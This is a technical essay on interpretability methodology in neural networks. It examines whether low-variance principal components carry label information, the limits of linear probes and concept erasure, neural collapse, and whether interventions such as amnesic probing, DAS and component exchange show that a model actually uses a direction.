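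You can't infer the participation ratio from the accuracy of the top-10 probe, or vice versa. A strong contrast between two classes of prompts tends to produce the pattern in the third row. Massive activations can produce something like the fourth, because the extreme values dominate PC1 while the information about a text's topic or sentiment lies in other components.

### A warning from regression

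Statisticians had the same argument about principal component regression, which replaces the predictors in a regression with their principal components. Several authors in the 1970s recommended dropping the components with little variance. Mosteller and Tukey thought such components unlikely to matter, because nature is "tricky, but not downright mean".

*A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) collects four counterexamples. In a chemical engineering problem with nine predictors, the eighth component belonged in the regression although it held only 0.06% of the variance. In an economic example with six predictors, the fourth and fifth components mattered although they held only 0.25% and 0.04% of the variance. The most useful components for predicting the start of the monsoon from ten weather variables were the eighth, second and tenth, in that order.

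His fourth example also explains how this can happen. Airports need to predict the height of the cloud base, which depends on humidity, and humidity is related to the difference between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. If they have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the principal component for their difference holds (1 − ρ)/2 of the total variance, or 0.5% when ρ is 0.99. In data from Cardiff Airport that also included the sea temperature, the last component was approximately this difference. It held 0.4% of the variance and was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

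The same thing could happen in a language model. If two quantities in its activations usually rise together and a label depends on which is larger, their difference determines the label even though it has low variance. Jolliffe chose his examples to make a point, so they don't show how common such cases are. He acknowledges that only the high-variance components mattered in the two best-known earlier examples, though a later analysis disputed this for one of them.

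### Equal roles, unequal variance

Jolliffe's predictors came from outside the regression, whereas a network learns its own activations. Training might therefore give more variance to the features that matter most for the output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to output several features at once, so that each feature had the same role in the output.

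One of these networks is the small one described earlier, in which an easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and a hard one for about 5%. Its input was a list of 32 binary values. The easy feature was one of these values, and the hard feature was whether four others contained an odd number of ones. Each feature determined one output.

More than half the variance in the layer just before the output lay along the easy feature's direction, so the layer's stable rank was below 2. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components in one of these networks, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, and it stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A researcher who probed only for the easy feature would find a low stable rank and a label that the leading components predict perfectly. Both findings would be correct,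 but concluding that the layer contained little else would overlook the hard feature, which is half of the network's task.

The hard feature affected the output despite its small variance. Adding or subtracting a multiple of its direction flipped the hard output and left the easy one unchanged, except at extreme strengths. Flipping the hard output also took a smaller change than flipping the easy one, as expected from their variances. For a balanced two-class feature, variance is proportional to the squared distance between the class means, so the easy feature's tenfold larger variance means its class means were about 3.2 times as far apart.

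Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the hard and easy features, though the easy feature still dominated. Adding more easy features pushed the hard one further down the list of principal components. Features present in 10% of the examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, partly because an uneven split adds less variance even if the class means stay equally far apart.

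Lampinen and colleagues later gave another reason complex features may look weak. All the natural ways to represent a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, but a network can compute a nonlinear feature through several sets of intermediate steps. The variance from this computation may then spread over several directions, with only part of it due to the final feature.

Simple features don't always have the most variance. In one set of image experiments, shape had more variance than colour in networks with residual connections, although the networks learned colour faster. In small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature could have slightly more variance than the easy one. A label's position among the components therefore isn't a reliable measure of how complex or important it is.

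### What a linear result leaves untested

Even when the first few components carry all the linear information about a label, the others may carry nonlinear information about it, as in the earlier example of two classes that differed only in how two components were correlated.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) used LEACE to remove linear information about three labels from the middle-layer activations of 13 language models. The labels were the gender of the person in a biography, the safety of a response, and sycophancy. They then trained a small neural network to recover each label from the nonlinear information that remained. On average, it was 18–19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

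Linear erasure was almost enough for sycophancy, so the average for gender and safety must have been higher, perhaps close to 28 points. Removing up to two more directions, those in which the classes' covariances differed most, reduced the overall average to about 9 points. About half of what remained after linear erasure therefore seems to come from differences in the classes' spread rather than their means.

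In these experiments, LEACE erased the linear information about a two-class label by removing only one dimension. A linear probe on the thousands of remaining dimensions would have performed at chance, and a researcher could easily have concluded that they contained no information about gender or safety. The claim that a few components carry "all the label information" should therefore be narrowed to "all the linearly decodable information" unless someone has also tried a nonlinear probe on the remaining components.

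Probing for one label also doesn't show whether other components carry other labels. In layer A above, the probe result covers only one direction, and each of the 999 unexamined directions could carry a different label just as accurately. The hard feature in the small network was one such label.

### Low rank in a set of probes

Some claims that a concept is "low-rank" are about a matrix of probe weights rather than the activations. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harmful content, such as employment scams and racial hate, on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and counted how many singular directions it took to reach 95% of the sum of squared singular values. One direction was enough at every layer except the second-to-last, and they concluded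 that the harmfulness subspace is low-rank.

The rows of this matrix are probes, not activations, so its rank measures how similar the 55 probes are. The rank can't exceed 55 even if the activations vary in thousands of directions. If all 55 probes pointed along PC1 of layer A, the matrix would have rank 1 and the layer's participation ratio would still be 984.

The probes are also similar because of how Shah and colleagues built them. Each one separated ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary instructions, and the ordinary instructions were apparently the same every time. Suppose that each probe's weight vector is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to one kind of harm, and that the specific parts are equally long and at right angles to each other and to the shared part. One direction then reaches 95% if the shared part is about 4.3 times as long as a specific part.

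The shared part includes whatever distinguishes all the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones, which could be wording or format as well as harmfulness. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data from the same sources but 65% on harmful prompts and mathematics problems from other datasets, so some of what they learned was probably specific to the original prompts. Comparing each kind of harm with harmless prompts on the same subject would better test whether the 55 kinds share a direction.

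Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second probe, which was still highly accurate. They take this as a sign that each kind of harm may have further, nonlinear structure. A simpler explanation, suggested by the theorem in *LEACE*, is that removing a probe's weight vector usually leaves the class means different.

A second linear probe can be accurate even when the class means differ along only one direction. Suppose the class means are 4 apart on each of two units, which vary independently within each class with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The best linear probe weights the less noisy unit four times as heavily. If we remove that probe's direction, a new linear probe is still right 93% of the time. If we instead remove the direction joining the two class means, which weights the units equally, every linear probe is at chance.

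### When training does compress the activations

Inferring low rank from a few label-carrying components is best supported in networks trained to predict the label itself. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers long after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They used three types of network and seven datasets with equally common classes.

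As training continued, the last-layer activations of each class's images converged towards their mean, a process Papyan and colleagues call neural collapse. The class means moved towards the corners of a simplex, where they are equally far from the overall mean and at equal angles to each other. The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron.

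In complete neural collapse with K classes, activations don't vary within a class and the class means vary equally in K − 1 directions, so the stable rank, participation ratio and both entropy measures all equal K − 1. A classifier with ten classes would have an effective rank of 9 however wide its last layer was. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would be 999, so neural collapse doesn't always produce a small number.

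This K − 1 describes the activations themselves. A classifier's score differences also span at most K − 1 dimensions in any network, trained or not, but that doesn't limit the activations' effective rank. Neural collapse produces low rank because training also removes the variation within classes. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports experiments that set the last layer's dimension to the number of classes and fixed the final classifier as a simplex. These changes reduced one network's memory use by over 20% without making it worse on new images, which suggests that the other dimensions weren't needed for that task.

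Networks that predict numbers can collapse too. According to *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024), when a network predicts n quantities, its last-layer activations collapse to n principal components, so a network that predicts a single score keeps only one. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found similar behaviour below the last layer. In one of their networks, which estimated people's ages from photographs, almost all the variance in the collapsed layers lay along one component. When several target quantities were redundant, collapsed networks learned only as many dimensions as the targets spanned.

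In both regression studies, collapse depended on regularisation, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, so a model can predict the target well without collapse. Papyan and colleagues measured neural collapse on the training images, and activations for new images may vary more within each class.

Probing a language model is usually very different. The model's weights stay fixed, so the probe's label can't have compressed the activations. The model's own training targets are the tokens in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands or more. That is well above the width of most layers, so a limit of K − 1 dimensions would have no effect. A language model fine-tuned as a sentiment classifier until it makes no training errors would be a closer match, at least in its last layers.

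### Evidence that would justify the inference

The most direct way to find out whether activations have low effective rank is to compute their spectrum, with the controls for extreme tokens, sample size and narrow inputs. Labels can still provide useful evidence, but the regression has to predict the activations from the label, which is the reverse of what a probe does.

Let f be the share of the total activation variance that lies between the means of K classes. These means span at most K − 1 dimensions, so the first K − 1 principal components hold at least a share f of the variance. For a given total, the sum of their squared variances is smallest when they are equal, which gives

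participation ratio ≤ (K − 1) / f².

If the difference between two classes accounts for 95% of the variance (f = 0.95), the participation ratio is at most 1.11. In complete neural collapse, f is 1 and the limit is K − 1, where K is the number of classes. In layer A, f is only 0.4%, even though the probe was right 97.7% of the time. The limit is then about 63,000, which is uninformative because the layer has 1,000 units and its participation ratio can't exceed that. A contrast set can raise f, so the low rank should be attributed to the model only if f stays high on broader inputs.

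Another claim is that only a few components carry any linearly decodable information, so the rest can be ignored. This needs many varied labels, and the squared correlations show how many are enough to be informative. If several scores are uncorrelated with each other, one component's squared correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. The first k components therefore satisfy

R²₁(k) + R²₂(k) + … + R²ₘ(k) ≤ k,

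where R²ⱼ(k) is the share of score j's variance that they explain.

Suppose a researcher tests 300 uncorrelated scores on a broad range of text, and probes on the full activation explain half the variance of each. The R² values sum to 150, so at least 150 components must carry linear information about these scores. If only 20 components did, the sum could not exceed 20, however many scores the researcher added. A sum that levels off near 20 as the set of labels grows would be good evidence that the readable information is confined to a few directions, provided that the labels cover what the model plausibly represents. Real labels are often correlated, but the researcher can first subtract from each score what the earlier ones predict. The R² values should be measured on examples the probes were not trained on.

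This test counts directions that contain readable information, regardless of their variance. Layer B has a participation ratio of 1.2, but each of its 999 low-variance directions could encode a different label.

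## Does the model use the components that carry the label?

A probe can find a label that the model never uses, so answering this question takes interventions, which change activations while the model runs.

### Why a decodable label may go unused

Suppose the rest of the model reads the activation h through one linear function, so that the output is g·h. Let gᵢ be the weight that this function gives to component i, λᵢ the component's variance and rᵢ its correlation with a score whose variance is 1. Because the components are uncorrelated,

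cov(output, score) = Σ gᵢ √λᵢ rᵢ.

A probe measures rᵢ and the spectrum gives λᵢ, but neither depends on gᵢ, the model's sensitivity to the component. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 10, a correlation of 0.9 with the score and a sensitivity of 0.01, so it contributes 0.09 to the covariance. A second has a standard deviation of 0.1, a correlation of 0.4 and a sensitivity of 10, so it contributes 0.4. The second component matters over four times as much for this behaviour, although it has a ten-thousandth of the variance and predicts the score less well.

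*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives formal versions of the same warning. In one case, a hidden cause drives both a recorded brain signal and the subject's response, so the signal predicts the response without causing it. In another, one signal affects the response only through a second signal. A decoder given both signals gains nothing from the first, even though the first is a cause. In a language model, other tokens and layers can be the hidden cause.

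### Three interventions

All three interventions use the mean activation μ and the principal components v₁, v₂, … computed on ordinary inputs. The researcher runs the model on a new input, replaces the activation h at the chosen place with an altered version h′, and then runs the remaining layers.

- To keep only the top k components, subtract the mean, project onto those components and add the mean back: h′ = μ + Σ (vᵢ·(h − μ)) vᵢ, where the sum runs from 1 to k.
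- To remove component i, set its coordinate to the average: h′ = h − (vᵢ·(h − μ)) vᵢ.
- To exchange component i, run the model on a base input and a source input, and give the base the source's coordinate: h′ = h_base + (vᵢ·h_source − vᵢ·h_base) vᵢ.

Each test needs a measure of the behaviour tied to the label, such as how much more likely the model is to output "true" than "false" after a statement. It also needs a measure of general performance, usually the next-token loss on unrelated text.

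| Intervention | Label-specific behaviour | General performance | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep top k | Intact | Intact | The top k components are enough for both |
| Keep top k | Intact | Much worse | They are enough for this behaviour, but other text needs more |
| Keep top k | Lost | Much worse | The behaviour needs later components, or the altered state disrupts the model |
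| Remove | Lost | Intact | The behaviour depends on the component |
| Remove | Lost | Much worse | The damage is general and says little about the label |
| Remove | Intact | Intact | The component is unused, or something else supplies the same information |
| Exchange | Follows the source | Intact | The component carries the label's value to the output |
| Exchange | Unchanged | Intact | The component's natural variation has little effect by itself |

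The result is hardest to interpret when removing a component has no effect, because another component may hold a copy of the label or later layers may compensate for the loss (self-repair). Exchanging a component has a similar weakness, because an untouched copy still carries the base input's value.

If removing a direction changes the behaviour, the experiment still needs a control, since any alteration might change it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction for an unwanted behaviour, which it calls derailing, on 50 training items, then removed it while the model answered 50 separate test items. It removed the direction at all 80 layers because later layers could have restored it after removal at only one. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the two sets of items swapped roles. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23. The behaviour therefore depends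 on the fitted direction, but the 9 and 5 remaining cases suggest that it also depends on something else.

Removing a component can also show what it does when nobody has chosen a label in advance. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the top component at one layer, and the model then answered directly instead of using its usual response format. The content of the answers mostly stayed the same.

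### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier did barely better than guessing the most common class, then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

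BERT has 768 units per layer, and its normal accuracy in this test was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
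| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech clearly matters for word prediction, because removing it hurt prediction much more than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, with 83–85% accuracy against about 59% for guessing, but removing them didn't hurt prediction. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for prediction, but they tested only six properties, so they could have missed any correlation that wasn't very strong.

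The dependency result is much weaker than it looks. Removing 738 directions left only 30 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. The theorem in *LEACE* shows that erasing the linear information about a label with 41 classes takes at most 40 dimensions, so the procedure removes far more than it has to.

The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In the tests above, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, normal accuracy was 57.7%. Removing the end-of-phrase information lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. This small difference suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a word from context.

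### General performance and the top components

Keeping only the top components usually makes a model's general performance much worse. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tried this in GPT-2 at blocks 3 to 8. The intact model had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 47. Keeping eight components preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity to 3,441. Keeping 256 preserved about 99.9% but still raised perplexity to 145.

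*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) compared the effects of keeping and removing principal components. In GPT-2's final layer, two components account for 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along both did not raise perplexity, while keeping only the top 32 components raised it from 29.3 to 269. Across six models, getting within 5% of the intact model's perplexity required keeping 70–90% of the final layer's dimensions, even when the directions were chosen for their effect on the output.

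Quemy also moved GPT-2's final activations a fixed distance along different directions, to test sensitivity separately from variance. He measured the change in the next-token distribution using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence averaged 0.12 for the eight highest-variance directions, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive.

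The top components can still matter. Quemy says removing them was harmless because he preserved the mean, and massive activations can act as a nearly constant bias that the model relies on. But he removed them at the final layer, where only the word-prediction step remains. In middle layers, a dominant PC1 often reflects the massive activations behind attention sinks, and many attention layers follow. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which removing individual weights that produce these activations could severely damage a language model.

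Average performance can also hide large differences between tokens. Quemy trained compressed representations to preserve GPT-2's predictions and found that eight dimensions were enough for 34% of tokens, while 39% needed more than 128. Rare words tended to need more dimensions. A label that concerns common words could therefore depend on a few components, even in a model that needs hundreds for text in general.

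### Probes and interventions on the same activations

Emneby and colleagues tested directly whether the direction a probe finds is one the model uses. They compared three ways of finding a direction for the same score. An unpenalised probe and a ridge probe are trained only to predict the score. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which serves as the causal reference, instead adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping in a source input's value along it produces the output expected for that source. They tried about a dozen ridge penalties and kept the one whose probe worked best under intervention.

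#### A toy transformer

The first experiment used a small transformer, with four layers of 64 units, that other researchers had trained to predict sequences of three symbols. A process with three hidden states generates the sequences. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, called its belief, which exactly determines the correct prediction for the next symbol. Emneby and colleagues could therefore calculate what the network should output after any change of belief.

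They fitted the probes to the beliefs for every sequence of one to eight symbols. They steered the network by making the smallest change to the activation that would shift the probe's reading to a chosen belief. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the resulting output and the correct one.

| Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
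|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe was about 40 times as accurate as the ridge probe at predicting beliefs, but steering with it had almost no effect. The unpenalised probe had 91.5% of its squared weight on one direction with a variance of around 10⁻¹⁸. A probe with very large weights on such low-variance directions changes its output in response to activation changes far too small to affect the network.

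Testing the unpenalised probe on sequences left out of training didn't reveal that steering with it would fail. Its loss on those sequences was 0.00043, much lower than the ridge probe's 0.0049. The low-variance directions contained information that predicted beliefs on new sequences, but the network didn't use it.

#### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

The second experiment used 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19". Emneby and colleagues probed the residual stream at layer 8, on the last token of the name, for the person's year of birth. They chose this layer because interventions worked best there. The next digit gives the decade, so they summarised the output as the average decade, from 0 to 9, weighted by the model's probabilities.

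They then exchanged one direction's value between two people. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, a successful exchange should move the model's answer from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared distance between the model's answer and the source person's decade.

| Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
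|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe's direction steers no better than leaving the activation alone, which also gives a loss of 13.7. The ridge direction nearly halves that loss. About 80% of its squared length lies along the DAS direction, although the ridge probe's training used no interventions. Raising the penalty further made the probe steer worse.

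Chance covariances give an unpenalised probe large weights on low-variance components, and 3,976 of the 4,096 covariances with birth year were within three standard errors of zero. Components that don't affect the output individually might still affect it together, so Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search every combination of the 100 components with the most weight in the unpenalised probe. These components held 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, and DAS found no direction among them that changed the output.

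The useful direction isn't near the top of the spectrum either. PC1 has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the 3.83 along the ridge direction. The variance along a direction is the average of the components' variances, weighted by the direction's squared weights, so PC1 can have at most 3.83/25,570, or 0.015%, of the ridge direction's squared weight. The ridge direction is high-variance, as Emneby and colleagues call it, only by comparison with the unpenalised probe. A random direction would have an average variance of at least 6.2 from its overlap with PC1 alone.

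#### How much control is it?

The exchanges only partly control the birth year the model gives. A loss of 13.7 corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 decades, which DAS reduces to 2.5. If the model's normal answers are accurate and every exchange moves the answer the same fraction of the way to the source's decade, that fraction is about 28% for the ridge direction and 32% for DAS.

The loss alone doesn't show that the answers move towards the source, though. The loss could be similar if the intervention merely erased the birth year and the model always gave the average decade. If the pairs of people are random and the model's normal answers are as spread out as the true decades, that loss would be half of 13.7, or about 6.9, which is close to the results for both methods. Measuring how strongly the new answers correlate with the source's decade, across many exchanges, would show whether the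 answers move towards the source or only towards the average.

The experiments tested one language model and used probes that predict continuous scores, while most probes predict classes. The theory shows why unpenalised probes can go wrong but doesn't guarantee that a ridge probe will find what the model uses.

#### Classes and other models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar gap for two-class labels. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each label they built a range of directions,

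(W + cI)⁻¹ d,

where d is the difference between the class means, W is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small c gives a direction that avoids noisy parts of the activation, as a good classifier should. A very large c gives the direction of d itself.

They added each direction to the activations, scaled so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, and compared the effects. At the main layer, the direction that classified best was never the one that steered best. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and label, the directions that steered best were at least as close to d as those that classified best.

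This is because classifying and steering call for different directions. In the earlier example of two units with equally separated class means and unequal noise, the best classifier gives the less noisy unit four times the weight, but turning a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other means moving both units by the same amount. The best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat d by 27–56%, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched.

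### Can an exchange succeed for the wrong reason?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an exchange can produce the right output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Its simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal, so the output equals x.

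With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, exchanging the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the third unit, which carries the signal, hasn't changed. The first unit differs between the inputs, and the exchange converts part of that difference into activity in the second unit, which is normally inactive.

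Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the correct answer is Mary. They trained a direction in the hidden units of one MLP layer to control which name the model preferred. Exchanging activations along this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although exchanging the whole layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In the same test on a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

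In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the term "illusion" and the evidence for it. They point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they consider this a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters because several parts of the model usually contribute to one answer.

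Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a faithful direction. For the third unit of the toy network, dropping the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that exchanging it gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they leave the direction at its reduced length, and rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again. After the same steps, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5, because in a network with a single output, only one direction can remain once the ignored part is dropped. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

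Emneby and colleagues reply that their exchanges in Llama copy values the source person actually has. This rules out extreme values along the chosen direction, but the toy exchange also copied a natural value, and combined it with the rest of the base's activation in a way that never occurs naturally. Their use of the residual stream is a better defence, since Makelov and colleagues consider it less prone to the problem.

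Principal components offer some further protection. Let P be the projection onto the exchanged direction and C the covariance matrix of the activations. With independent base and source inputs, the altered activations have covariance

(I − P)C(I − P) + PCP.

This equals C if the direction is a principal component, because the coordinate along it is uncorrelated with the coordinates along the other components. Exchanging a principal component therefore preserves the mean and covariance of the activations, provided the inputs come from the population used to find the components. In the toy network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 isn't a principal component, and exchanging it gives the silent second unit a variance equal to half that of the input.

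But preserving the covariance doesn't guarantee a natural activation. Suppose the activations lie on a circle, with the base at (1, 0) and the source at (0, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, where no natural activation lies.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds such departures across a wide range of intervention methods and distinguishes harmless ones from those that activate hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds cases where the correct verdict is known, so researchers can check whether their methods detect harmful departures.

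### Strong effects with weak decoding

Activations can also strongly affect the output even when a probe recovers little from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a vision transformer trained to count objects. The model divides the image into patches and collects the answer in an extra token.

One experiment ran the model on two images, one with two objects and one with only the first of them, and copied the activation of the shared object's patch between the runs. In the middle layers, this switched the answer to the other image's count, although probes on such patches predicted the count poorly. In the final layers, probes on the patches were over 90% accurate, but copying their activations no longer affected the answer. Probes on the extra token also reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying its activation changed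 the answer only near the last layers.

The middle layers are probably still moving information from the patches to the extra token, so changes to the patches can still affect the answer. In later layers, the patches hold the count, but the model doesn't use it. The low probe accuracy is weaker evidence, because the probes had only about 750 training images for 768 units, and a whole patch may encode the count nonlinearly.

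*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) identified a single direction in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, whose effect under intervention was 38 standard deviations above the average for random directions of the same length. A probe on this direction distinguished navigation problems from logic problems 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions and 100% for the full activation. Accuracy varied so much among random directions that 54% isn't unusual. The direction may also control something other than problem type, in which case a different label might be easy to read from it.
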